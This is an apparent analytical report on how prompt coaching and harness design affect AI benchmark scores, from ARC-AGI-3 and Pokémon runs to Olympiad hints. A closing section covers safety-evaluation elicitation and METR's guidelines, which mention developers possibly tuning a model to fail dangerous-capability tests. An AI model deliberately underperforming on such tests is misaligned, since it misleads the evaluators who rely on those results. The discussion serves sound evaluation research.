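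The meaning of this difference is less clear. The last of the five steps is writing the JSON, so a prompt at k = 4 already contains the result. Llama's mean of 3.68 implies that at least 13 of its 19 successes needed all four steps, where little remained except to copy a number into the right format. It failed another 36 questions even at k = 4. When An and colleagues tested each skill separately, Llama 3B was the worst of the six models at producing JSON, with 38% accuracy. Many of its "never solved" questions may therefore reflect trouble with formatting rather than with time, which would make formatting an auxiliary factor in Millière and Rathkopf's sense.

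In a control experiment, An and colleagues kept the rewritten questions but replaced the results in them with placeholders such as "[VALUE]". They used only questions that a model had failed alone and then solved with help. With placeholders, three models solved between 7.6% and 14.4% of these questions, so most of the gain came from the supplied results rather than the rewording.

The paper presents this as evidence that scaffolding has an effect distinct from leaking information. The experiment seems to show nearly the opposite, since the model succeeds by using information in the prompt. k can still be useful as a measure of how much of the work someone else had to do, but a high k is poor evidence that the model has a hidden ability.

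### Hints for an office worker

In *The Agent's First Day*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026) gave an agent graded hints. Their benchmark, Trainee-Bench, simulates a company in which the agent is a new intern. The agent gets its tasks but not the manuals, passwords or unwritten rules it needs, so it must search the company's files or ask simulated colleagues. Its score is the share of checkpoints it passes.

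GPT-4o, a 2024 model, averaged 0.24 on a subset of hard tasks when it worked alone and 0.83 with human hints. Letting the agent learn from experience added just 0.04. In this "self-evolution" process, the agent received feedback after a day's work on the checkpoints it had missed, wrote down lessons and used them on a similar set of tasks. Fu and colleagues observed that an agent often failed at a different checkpoint the next day, so the lesson it had written didn't apply.

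They describe the hints for two tasks in detail. In one, the agent plans an advertising campaign within a budget, using maps that show where the target customers live. In the other, it plans a team event.

| Stage | Advertising hint | Score | Event hint | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.31 | None | 0.17 |
| 1 | The correct customer data | 0.62 | The valid dates and all the files | 0.72 |
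| 2 | The right algorithm, without the correct data | 0.85 | Which data to use, and how | 0.72 |
| 3 | The algorithm and the correct data | 1.00 | The full strategy | 0.72 |

The two tasks average exactly 0.24 without hints, which suggests that the headline result may come from these two tasks alone. (With the final hints they average 0.86 instead of the reported 0.83, so the match isn't perfect.)

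The advertising agent lacked both correct data and a good method, which was to treat the choice of channels as a knapsack problem, in which one picks the most valuable set of items that fits a limit. A hint supplying either one helped, but the agent needed both for a perfect score. The event agent reached 0.72 once it knew the dates, and advice about strategy didn't raise its score further because it kept making calculation mistakes. Similarly, the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help models that lost track of the disks.

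The minimum guidance level also depends on the pass mark. If a score of 0.7 counts as success, the agent needs the stage 2 hint for advertising and the stage 1 hint for the event. If only a perfect score counts, it needs the stage 3 hint for advertising and never completes the event. A high partial score can also be misleading. At stage 2, the advertising agent scored 0.85 even though it ran the right algorithm on its own wrong data and got a factually wrong answer.

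### Ladders made of instructions

A series of hints can guide a model without supplying results. Cybench, a 2024 benchmark of tasks from hacking competitions, is an early example with agents. It splits tasks into subtasks, each with a question about one intermediate finding, such as which file holds the passwords. The agent learns from the question what to look for next but still has to find the answer, so this is much weaker help than STaD's solved steps.

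Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, built a "scaffold ladder" for a research task. The agent, Claude Code, had to choose 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 to train a model that answers questions about images. It could train and test the model ten times, revising its choice after each round. A random choice scored 31.9 on average, and training on the whole pool scored 37.1.

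| Instructions to the agent | Mean score | Range | Rounds that tried a new type of method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open prompt | 33.7 | 32.5 to 34.0 | 27% |
| Optional list of strategies | 33.8 | 33.7 to 34.0 | 43% |
| Optional summaries of research papers | 33.6 | 33.4 to 33.7 | 38% |
| Must justify each round with evidence | 32.9 | 32.5 to 33.3 | 34% |
| Must adapt a published method in each round | 34.0 | 32.6 to 34.9 | 67% |

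With the open prompt, the agent mostly adjusted the proportions of its existing mixture. With optional guidance, it considered a wider range of methods but still tended to choose the least demanding version of each. Only the mandatory instruction to adapt a published method changed its approach substantially, and that condition also produced the best single result, 34.9.

This ladder runs from optional to compulsory guidance, not necessarily from less help to more. Requiring the model to justify each round with evidence raised the share of rounds that an annotating model judged to rest on concrete evidence from 57% to 91%, but the score fell. So an evaluator can't assume scores will rise with each rung. Kang and colleagues also point out that the two compulsory versions combine several changes, so the experiment can't show which one mattered.

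### Two models with the same score

Suppose an evaluator gives two models the same 100 tasks at each level of this report's scale, adding the new text to the text from the levels below. These numbers are invented:

| Guidance level | Added text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Task and action format | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | Effort | 44% | 31% |
| 2 | General method | 60% | 33% |
| 3 | Domain facts | 65% | 37% |
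| 4 | Strategy for this benchmark | 69% | 55% |
| 5 | A hint for each task | 74% | 81% |
| 6 | The solution | 98% | 98% |

An ordinary leaderboard would list the two models as equal, even though model A doubles its score when given text that contains no information about the tasks. Model A could evidently do many of these tasks all along but failed them by stopping early or making careless mistakes. A company that plans to use model A with a sensible general prompt can expect a score of about 60% on similar work.

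Model B gains almost nothing from general advice, so its failures probably don't come from lack of effort. It improves when given a strategy and improves again with a hint for each task. These results support the claim that B can carry out an expert's plan, but not that it could have found the plan itself. They also don't show whether B is unable to form a strategy or just lacked a fact that any person would know. The evaluator would have to read the prompts and logs to tell.

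At level 5, B is ahead of A. Someone who compared the models only with task-specific hints would conclude that B is better, while someone who used a general prompt would conclude that A is much better. Both comparisons would be accurate, but they measure performance at different levels of guidance.

Level 6 measures very little of either model's ability at the tasks. It's still a useful check, because a model that fails with the solution in its prompt has some other problem, such as a tool that doesn't work or a format it can't produce.

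### What can go wrong with the count

The levels are ordered but not evenly spaced. The step from "keep going" to "make a plan" is much smaller than the step from a hint to the solution, so a mean level of 2.5 has no clear interpretation. The median is safer because it depends only on the order. It can also include tasks that a model never solves, which count as above the top level. In the invented example, assuming that no model loses a task it had solved at a lower level, the median minimum guidance level is 2 for A and 4 for B.

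That assumption can fail. Skills made some SkillsBench tasks harder, and an agent might solve a task at level 2 but fail it at level 3 because the added text distracted it. The formula for k uses only the first success, so k doesn't reflect later failures.

Luck also lowers the count. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task whatever the prompt contains, fails alone, and then gets one attempt at each of four levels of help, it has a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of succeeding at least once. The evaluator would therefore usually conclude that the model needed help, even though the help had no effect. An and colleagues reduced this problem by running each model without randomness, though a reworded question can still lead a model to the right answer by accident. For an agent, it would be better to require several successes at a level, such as four out of five, before counting the task as solved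 there.

When hints accumulate, the number a model needed doesn't show which hint mattered. STaD always reveals the first step first, so a model with k = 3 may have needed all three results or only the third. Trainee-Bench avoided this problem in its advertising task by giving the two main hints separately and then together.

Counts from different tasks are hard to compare because each ladder divides its task into different steps. A model shown two of two steps has almost nothing left to do, while a model shown two of six still has most of the problem to solve. The results also depend on the teacher that writes the ladder. When An and colleagues replaced the teacher with Claude Opus 4.6 on the time questions, an average of 3.7 of each tested model's five most frequent sticking points stayed the same. That is reasonable agreement, but more than one in four changed.

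### Do stronger models need less guidance?

The most direct evidence comes from STaD, which changed only the text of the question. An and colleagues report the mean k for a smaller and a larger model from each of three families, on three groups of time questions. The larger model had a lower mean k and left fewer questions unsolved in all nine comparisons. The comparisons aren't independent, because the three groups come from one benchmark. All the models are small by current standards, with at most 8 billion weights, and none acted as an agent.

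For stronger models, the main evidence concerns whole harnesses. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses. In one, the model alternated between thinking and acting in a simple loop. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, all run by the same model. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan and then carried it out. In a preregistration published before he collected data, Starace predicted that the strongest models would be the least sensitive to the choice of harness.

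The table shows how far apart a model's scores were, in percentage points. It leaves out runs that failed because of a software bug affecting Anthropic's models. The "same tools" columns compare only the last two harnesses.

| Model | Easier questions, all harnesses | Easier, same tools | Harder questions, all harnesses | Harder, same tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
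| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.4 | 0.5 | 22.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.7 | 1.3 | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

On the easier questions, the prediction held for Anthropic's three models. On the harder ones, Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap of any model, scoring 56% in the simple loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Starace therefore rejected his prediction and concluded that the effect of the harness doesn't necessarily shrink as models improve.

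The 28-point gap needs two qualifications. It falls to 14 points if the runs that hit the bug count as wrong answers. The true gap may lie between these figures, because the bug occurred when an agent fetched web pages, and questions that require many pages may be harder than average. Also, unlike the other two harnesses, the simple loop had a web browser instead of a search tool and lacked a text editor. Starace acknowledges this and calls the comparison between the other two harnesses the clean one.

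In that cleaner comparison, Opus scored almost the same in both harnesses on the harder questions, while Haiku scored 51% in the simple loop and 25% when it had to write a full plan first. So among Anthropic's models, the weakest was by far the most sensitive to the harness, as he had originally predicted. The choice of tools may explain much of Opus's 28 points. The extra structure apparently lowered Haiku's score, so its result doesn't show that it needed more guidance. None of the models had reasoning turned on, which may have made the required plan matter more.

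A much larger study found that the harness made little difference to success. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific fields, in a test environment called Corral. They used separate questions to estimate each model's knowledge and reasoning ability, then calculated how well these and other factors predicted success. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation they could explain, the type and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the harness for 1.5%.

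These percentages exaggerate the contrast, because variance grows with the square of the effect. A factor with 1.5% of the variance has about a fifth of the typical effect of one with 41.4%, not a twenty-eighth. The percentages also depend on which models and harnesses the researchers chose. Corral compared three models of very different strength but only two harnesses, both fairly plain loops that differ mainly in how the model calls its tools. Adding a harness with expert strategies would probably have increased the share of variance due to the harness. The GAIA harnesses differed more from one another, so the two studies don't really conflict.

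Corral also included a text-only experiment, which is more relevant to prompt coaching. Ríos-García and colleagues copied the opening steps of a successful run into the agent's conversation before it started. In tasks with a well-defined procedure, such as training a model to predict a material's properties, one or two steps were enough to raise the agent's score. When the agent had to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify an unknown molecule, it improved only if it received nearly the whole successful run. The same models needed very different amounts of guidance depending on the task, so a single number for how much help a model needs would be misleading.

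Some entrants to ARC Prize's 2026 competition found that their hand-built tools hurt their agents. This fits the view that strong models do better with less support, but the result is about tools, not prompt wording.

A stronger model could also need less help with any particular task and still gain just as much from help across a benchmark. Suppose guidance triples a model's odds of success. A model that solves 5% of the tasks alone would rise to about 14%, one at 50% to 75%, and one at 95% to 98%. The model in the middle gains the most, and a harder benchmark can bring a strong model's success rate back to that middle range. This could explain why Opus was so sensitive on GAIA's harder questions and hardly at all on the easier ones. It also fits Qian and colleagues' finding that a stronger model gained fewer points but corrected a similar share of its errors. To find out whether models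 are becoming less dependent on guidance, an evaluator would have to give old and new models the same tasks and tools, and change only the text.

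## Whether coaching is fair assistance

Whether coaching is fair depends on the claim the score is used to support, so knowing how much guidance a model needs does not settle the question. Suppose an agent with a coached prompt solves 70% of a benchmark's tasks. Its developer might cite this to show that the underlying model beats a rival's, that the agent is good enough to sell, that it does as well as people, or that it can handle an unfamiliar task alone. The same sentence of coaching can invalidate one of these claims without affecting another.

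| Claim | What a fair test requires | Coaching that spoils it |
|---|---|---|
| This model is better than that one | Both models get equivalent prompts, tools and memory | Advice written to fix one model's faults |
| This product works | The agent has the prompt that customers get | Advice added only for the test |
| This system matches people | The system and the people get equivalent help | Facts or strategies that nobody gave the people |
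| This model can handle a new task alone | Nobody has prepared the model for such tasks | Any strategy for the task or for others like it |

These requirements can conflict. A company that always gives its agent a page of advice should include that page when it tests the agent, but the page would invalidate a test of whether the model can do the task without advice.

### Comparing models and comparing systems

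Zhu and colleagues ask evaluators to declare a "candidate boundary", which separates the thing under test from its surroundings. If the candidate is a model, the prompt lies outside the boundary, so every model should get the same prompt or an equivalent one. If the candidate is a complete agent, the prompt is part of it, so each entrant may write its own, as long as all the agents face the same tasks, scoring rules and spending limits.

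A coached prompt is a legitimate part of an entry when an evaluation compares agents. If the evaluation compares models, the prompt is legitimate only if every model gets it, and the result holds only for that prompt.

The argument for giving every model the same prompt is that, with different prompts, nobody can tell whether the models or the prompts caused a gap in scores. The best reply is that the same prompt can help some models more than others.

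In *Research Notes*, a 2025 post, an anonymous experimenter ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on the video game Pokémon Red in essentially the same harness. Claude worked well when each tool result contained about seven separate pieces of text describing the game. Gemini consistently noticed the screenshot only when the text came in a single block. o3 often overlooked tool results, so he moved the same information into a user message. All three models got the same facts, and identical formatting would have made the comparison less fair. Zhu and colleagues allow for such differences in format by accepting conditions that are "semantically matched".

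Advice is much harder to match. If one model stops too early and another persists in its mistakes, the sentences that correct these faults aren't equivalent. An evaluator could give each developer the same number of hours to write a prompt using practice tasks. That would be a fair contest, but it would compare the prompt writers as well as the models.

Zhu and colleagues object to testing every model in a real commercial agent, which some people prefer because customers use those agents and not a researcher's plain loop. They argue that a company may have designed its agent around its own model, so another model may do badly there because the instructions don't suit it. They admit that no reference harness is neutral either, and that one may suit some model families better than others. They therefore propose publishing separate rankings for models and agents, and stating the configuration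 with each result. Some worry that a standard harness would discourage people from inventing better ones, but people could still compete in the agent ranking.

### The intelligence of the prompt's author

ARC Prize made a stricter rule for its official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, which excludes any harness built for the games. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the benchmark is meant to test the general intelligence of AI systems, not the cleverness of the people who prepare them for it. One can set out the argument like this:

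1. General intelligence is the ability to deal with problems that nobody specifically prepared the system for.
2. Someone who writes a strategy for these games has already dealt with part of the problem.
3. A score achieved with that strategy therefore includes some of that person's work.
4. So the score overstates the general intelligence of the model.

François Chollet, who designed the benchmark and co-founded ARC Prize, defended the rule when critics blamed the low scores on the bare prompt. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports his argument that ordinary people can play the games without instructions or tools, so an artificial general intelligence shouldn't need handcrafted prompts. He saw only two consistent positions: either such an intelligence is possible and will eventually solve the games by itself, or AI is a kind of automation that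 will always need a person's help with each new task.

His argument works well when the claim is that a model can handle a new task alone. But the two positions leave out the most likely near future, in which models need help with some new tasks, but less each year. Coached scores are useful for tracking that change. ARC Prize also accepts that better harnesses have economic value, and it keeps a separate community leaderboard for them, where most scores are unverified.

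A more serious objection is that human intelligence goes into every part of a model. People write the training data, design the exercises and choose the hidden instructions behind a commercial service. It may therefore seem arbitrary to forbid a helpful sentence in the tester's prompt but let the developer train the same habit into the model. The paper predicts that the best ideas from harnesses will move into the models. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique before OpenAI built it into o1.

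The best defence of the rule is that it depends on how general the help is, not where someone puts it. A habit of reasoning in steps has to work for tax questions and poems as well as grid games, while a strategy for ARC-AGI-3 works only on that benchmark.

Enforcing this is difficult. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires a commercial service to earn more than $10 million a month before its models can appear on the verified leaderboard, on the theory that a company with so many customers is under pressure to make its models good at many things. But such a company could add a paragraph about grid games to its hidden instructions without bothering its customers. Keeping the test games private prevents anyone from including their solutions, though a general strategy for exploring them would still help.

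The argument about the author's intelligence is also very weak against general encouragement, such as "Keep going until you have solved every level", as long as every model gets it.

### What human testers get

Chollet's argument relies on a comparison with people, so it matters how those people were prepared. Andrew Lampinen, who gave models the kind of preparation that human subjects had received in a grammar experiment, argues for matching the two. If the people in a study had instructions, practice and feedback, a fair comparison should give the model something equivalent, usually through its prompt. Otherwise, a difference in preparation may be mistaken for a difference in ability.

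ARC Prize accepts much of this principle, and it gave its human testers no task-specific instructions. But it did pay them between $115 and $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved, according to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper. It also excluded the sessions of a few people who rushed through the games with little effort.

The human results therefore come from people with a reason to keep trying. The closest equivalent in a prompt is a level 1 instruction about effort, such as "do not give up". This isn't the same as a $5 bonus, and it might make no difference to a current model. But it is much easier to defend as equal treatment of people and machines than "try each action once and record which cells change", because nobody gave the human testers a strategy.

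The baseline is also higher than the average tester's performance. For each level, ARC Prize uses roughly the median result among people who completed it, which leaves out those who got stuck. OpenAI estimated from the gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, so a system can fall well short of the human baseline and still match the average tester.

Lampinen's principle is hard to apply beyond the experiment. Adults have spent decades handling objects, and many have played video games, while models have read more text than anyone could in a lifetime. An evaluator who tried to compensate for all such differences would never finish the prompt, and every addition would be open to dispute. It seems more practical to match what the experimenters provided, such as instructions, practice rounds, feedback and incentives, and to treat other differences as part of what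 each test-taker brings.

### Testing a model as people use it

OpenAI's objection to the ARC-AGI-3 test concerned memory rather than advice. The official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, but OpenAI trains its models to keep that reasoning from one step to the next, and they do so in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI argued that evaluators should use the settings customers use, even when comparing models. Switching to OpenAI's memory settings had nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games, to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens.

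OpenAI found that Sol had been working out each game afresh on every turn in these attempts, because it had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. When its reasoning was retained, Sol took less time on each move and followed more coherent strategies.

The obvious reply is that a test built around each company's preferred settings no longer compares models under one set of conditions. In September 2026, ARC Prize decided to report both kinds of result. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. ARC Prize published these scores for GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games, a set it keeps unpublished but has to show to the companies whose models it tests:

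| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best run with the Provider Adapter cost $18,817, less than the $26,098 for the best Standard run, so higher spending doesn't explain the higher scores. The small differences in the right-hand column probably mean nothing, since ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run for each score.

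In the Standard column, Astra oddly did worse with low reasoning than with none, possibly because a model with reasoning turned off works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness carries forward, while a model on the low setting does so in private reasoning that is then lost. If so, the same interface affects models differently depending on where they do their reasoning, and giving every model the same conditions is less neutral than it sounds.

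With that reservation, the Standard results are better for comparing models from different companies. The Provider Adapter results are a better guide to what a customer can expect. They also seem closer to the human test, because the human testers could remember their earlier moves. ARC Prize used runs with the Provider Adapter to compare Astra with people, and found that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

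OpenAI's claims about memory don't support coaching, because the model itself produces the retained reasoning and the summaries. Someone could accept all of those claims and still object to a prompt that tells the model how to explore.

The principle of testing a product as customers use it justifies some coaching. If a coding agent's standard instructions tell it to persist and to run the tests, removing that advice would produce a score for a product that nobody uses. The principle covers only advice in the prompt that customers get for their own work, so it does not justify a paragraph that the developer adds for one benchmark, however sensible that paragraph is.

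Reporting two scores works only if people don't confuse them. Many news stories compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had done the same. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement over 7.8%.

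According to OpenAI, the memory features used to reach the 99.9% are already on in ChatGPT and Codex, so people who use those products are sold the assembled system. TNW also says that any developer can use the same features. Its conclusion that an assembled system achieved the score, while what is sold is a model, is therefore too simple.

Sol's 38.3% is also not comparable with Astra's 99.9%, even though both models had OpenAI's memory features, because Sol was scored on the public games and Astra on the semi-private ones. There is no simple way to correct for this, since ARC Prize's own documents conflict on which set is harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as materially easier, but in its current policy ARC Prize describes them as harder and expects higher scores on the semi-private set.

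### Pokémon and the case for compensation

In 2025, thousands of people watched language models play Pokémon on live streams. Finishing one of these games takes a person dozens of hours of exploring, solving puzzles and winning battles. David Hershey, who works at Anthropic, ran Claude on Pokémon Red, and a software engineer unaffiliated with Google ran Gemini on the nearly identical Pokémon Blue. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished its game in May 2025, while Claude was still stuck, and many people took this as a win for Google's model.

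Claude and Gemini received very different help. Claude got screenshots with coordinates and coloured squares showing where it could walk, a tool for walking to a chosen square, and criticism from a second copy of Claude. The Gemini harness took more information directly from the game's memory. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokemon Blue* describes how the harness also kept a text map of explored areas and let Gemini hand difficult routes and boulder puzzles to specialised copies of itself.

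A comment on *Research Notes* points out that the Gemini harness even labelled the trees that the player can cut down. The game requires the player to cut some of these, and Claude had great trouble telling them from ordinary trees. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini played "roughly as well" without the game's images.

Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026), in *The PokeAgent Challenge*, conclude that the models could not be compared because their games, harnesses and measures of progress differed. The developer of the Gemini project had already asked people not to treat it as a benchmark in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), a page of answers to viewers' questions.

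#### Was it cheating?

On the same page, the developer argues that his help wasn't cheating. He changed the harness during the first run, but says he was improving Gemini's general reasoning and decisions, not giving it a walkthrough or directions for particular places. Every 25 turns, a copy of Gemini suggested what to do next, but its suggestions came from the model's own training and were often wrong. He had considered giving it an outside walkthrough but decided this would be unfair.

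He admits to one exception. He told Gemini that it had to talk to a certain enemy twice to get the key to a lift, a requirement he attributes to a bug in the game. That is a level 5 hint. The game can't continue without the key, and one hint at a point like that can decide whether a model finishes, so it is hard to dismiss even though it was one sentence in a run of more than 100,000 actions.

Critics objected mainly that he had kept adding help during the run. In April he added the pathfinding agent, and Gemini then solved a maze it had been stuck on. One instruction in the prompt reportedly told it to use the Surf ability when a long route crossed water. A viewer also said he told Gemini to stay on one floor and solve the maze there, but Gemini didn't do so. Such changes belong at about level 4 even when they name no particular place, because someone has watched the model fail and diagnosed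 the problem.

Some viewers replied that companies also repair the harness when an agent gets into trouble, so a run with repairs is a realistic picture of how people use AI. This is a reasonable defence of a claim about products, but the harness that reached the end of the game wasn't the one that started it, and a customer would need a single version that can do the whole job. The developer addressed this in a second run by restarting the game with prompts and tools that wouldn't change during the run. He said that if a limitation of the system left Gemini permanently stuck, he would improve the harness and begin again.

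#### Help with seeing and remembering

The developer had a different argument for the map. He said that people build a mental map as they play and that language models couldn't yet do so without help, so the map only compensated for that limitation. *Research Notes* proposes a similar standard, under which help is fair if it works around things the model "clearly is not built for", such as long-term memory and good vision, and still leaves most of the reasoning and decisions to the model.

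This is a sensible standard for someone who wants to test planning rather than vision. Its weakness is that help with remembering or seeing can easily include help with deciding. The same author gave his models a tool for attaching permanent labels to places on the map. They hardly used it until he added what he calls "some aggressive coaching in the system prompt", including an order to label every door and staircase after going through it. He asks readers whether that was fair.

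By his own standard, the tool seems to have been fair and the order less so. The tool stores information for a model with a poor memory, while the order tells the model which information is worth storing. He says he added the order because the model didn't know this mattered. He also improved Claude's progress through a forest maze by telling it to perform a "depth-first search", which means following one path to its end before going back to try another. In doing so, he chose a method of exploration that the model would otherwise have had to choose itself.

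The Gemini map may have had a similar effect. After finishing the game, Gemini went back to Mt. Moon, a cave it had already explored, and got lost. One viewer suspected this happened because the completed map no longer had blank areas for the model to head toward. If so, Gemini had been using the map to decide where to go next as well as to see where it had been.

It can also be hard to tell which weakness a model needs help with. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both got stuck late in Pokémon Red on puzzles where the player pushes boulders onto floor switches. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a post from May 2026, says they couldn't see the switches. But someone who had watched Opus 4.6 replied that it could see them and usually dismissed them as decoration, which would be a failure of reasoning. If the harness had labelled each switch, the first observer could have called the labels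 help with vision, and the second a hint to the puzzle.

#### Later runs with less help

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 with less coaching than earlier Claude models had when they failed. By then Hershey had removed the second Claude that criticised the first one's play, the hints about interpreting the images, and some of the general advice. But he had also let the model zoom in on the screen, save screenshots and press a button several times in one step, and nobody has published a run of the older models with these additions.

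The Gemini developer gradually removed help too. According to the same post, Gemini finished Pokémon Blue in about March 2026 without the map, the ready-made agents for routes and boulders, or the data on where it could walk. It could still write programs to find its way. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed, a remake of the same game, with a harness that supplied only images.

These results are good evidence that newer models don't need much of the help that the 2025 models got. When Karten and colleagues ran a competition on another Pokémon game in 2025, no leading model made meaningful progress without an elaborate harness. The test covered only the opening of the game, which average players finished in about 80 minutes.

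Pokémon results are weaker evidence that a model could do the same in an unfamiliar game. Pokémon walkthroughs are common online, and both Claude and Gemini often recall details of the game, such as where to find important items. Removing the hints from a prompt doesn't remove the walkthroughs from the training data. ARC Prize commissioned new games and kept most of them private to avoid this problem.

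### General hints at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students, who have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of its Gemini Deep Think model had solved five of that year's problems within the time limit. The contest's graders gave it 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind also disclosed that it had given the model a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and added general hints about Olympiad problems to its instructions.

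The announcement didn't quote the hints, so outsiders couldn't judge how specific they were. "Try small cases first" would be level 2 advice that any mathematics teacher might give. A list of techniques that often work in Olympiad geometry would be closer to level 4. Either would be very different from "use induction on the first problem", which someone could write only after seeing the problems.

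A good argument for allowing such hints is that students who reach the Olympiad have usually had years of training, in which their coaches gave them exactly this sort of advice. By Lampinen's principle, the model may have it too. But students can't take their coach's notes into the exam. They have to remember the right tip and notice when it applies, while the model has the whole list in its prompt. General hints therefore only slightly weaken the claim that the system can prove difficult theorems, since it still has to find the proofs. They are a stronger reason to doubt that it won gold under the same conditions as the students.

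Terence Tao, a mathematician and Olympiad gold medallist, made a broader version of this point at the time. He asked people to imagine a team of students competing under different rules. They might get several days for each problem, or be allowed textbooks and calculators. They might work together, with a leader who rewrites the problems in a more convenient form and steers them towards promising ideas. The leader might then submit only their best solutions, or withdraw the team without telling anyone if none was good enough. The students would still have produced every solution, but Tao thought that a team too weak for a bronze medal under the normal rules might reach gold under some of these.

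He therefore warned against comparing AI systems' results with each other or with people's unless someone other than the competing companies had set the test conditions. OpenAI announced the same score of 35 that week for an experimental model, but former medallists it had recruited graded the answers, so the two scores don't show that the models were equally good.

In Tao's example, the leader's hints are only one of many changes that could turn a poor result into a gold medal. Google DeepMind's hints were also not the only help its model had. The model explored many possible solutions in parallel, which no student can do in four and a half hours, and this may have mattered far more than the hints. Running the model again without the hints would have tested this directly, but the announcement gave no such score. The model scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold, so if the hints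 added even one point, it would have won silver without them.

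## Coaching in safety evaluations

In a contest between models, the concern is that coaching makes a model look better than it is. A government testing whether a model could help someone attack a power station has the opposite concern, that too little coaching makes the model look safer than it is. The model may fail only because the prompt lacks one sentence of advice that an attacker could supply. Other safety tests check whether a model deceives people or breaks rules of its own accord. In those tests, a sentence in the prompt can cause the behaviour that the evaluator then reports.

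The first kind of test measures capability and the second measures propensity. Suppose s(p) is a model's success rate on a dangerous task with prompt p, and P is the set of prompts that a misuser could plausibly get hold of. A capability test looks for the highest success rate in that set:

capability = max { s(p) : p in P }

An evaluator who tries only a few prompts may miss the best one, so too little coaching makes the estimate too low. (Keeping the best of many noisy scores makes it too high, but the evaluator can correct this by running the winning prompt again.)

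A propensity test needs an average. If w(p) is the share of real use that involves prompt p, and r(p) is how often the model misbehaves with it, then:

propensity = Σ w(p) × r(p)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 80% of runs when its prompt contains a certain nudge and never otherwise, and one real prompt in a thousand contains the nudge. The true rate is 0.08%, so an evaluator who tests only the nudged prompt reports a rate a thousand times too high. The nudged result is still useful, because a company with a million runs a day could expect 800 incidents daily.

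### How much prompting a test for danger needs

The nonprofit METR (2024), which tests models for dangerous abilities, published guidelines for choosing how much help to give a model. Under them, tests aim to measure what someone could get from the model "with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", which covers better prompts, better tools and some further training. METR gives three reasons for not testing the model as it comes: a thief or an employee might modify it, a large number of users might try many different prompts, and a developer might have adjusted it to fail the tasks in the test.

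The evaluator works with two sets of tasks. On the development set, they read the model's failures and improve its prompts, tools and training. They then score it on a separate test set, where the treatment of a failure depends on its cause:

| Kind of failure | One of METR's examples | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent submits its answer unchecked, with plenty of budget left | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
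| Tradeoff | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Fix it as above, or accept it if a fix from the development set didn't carry over |
| Real | The agent reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept | Leave it as a failure |

This gives a fairly clear rule for coaching. METR counts a failure as spurious if the model lacked a fact or advice that one standard text in every prompt could supply, and as real if it lacked a hint that only helps with a particular task. On this report's scale of guidance, evaluators may add any amount of general encouragement and method (levels 1 and 2), but not a hint for a single test task (level 5). They may develop a strategy for the benchmark (level 4) on the development set, but it must then work on tasks they haven't tuned it to.

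Counting an unfinished run as a success is far more generous than any leaderboard's scoring, but it makes sense for an upper limit because an attacker would tell the agent to check its work. METR also bars evaluators from using their discretion over reruns to lower the total, and requires them to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically.

METR described the guidelines as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not yet run a full evaluation with them. The categories also overlap. Giving up on a task with budget to spare is a spurious failure and abandoning a particular approach too easily is a tradeoff, but telling the agent to "keep going" might fix either. The division into development and test tasks has lasted, however. It is also in the example protocol that METR (2024) published at the same time, and NAAIMES (2026), an international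 network of government AI testing bodies, still refers evaluators of agents to that protocol.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the checklist that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has for its own researchers. They set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data from leaking into their prompts, and report both the prompts that helped and those that didn't. They also fix obvious failures and aim to try every prompting technique that might raise the score. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as using five to twenty times the training compute, so a poor result from a bare prompt isn't very reassuring.

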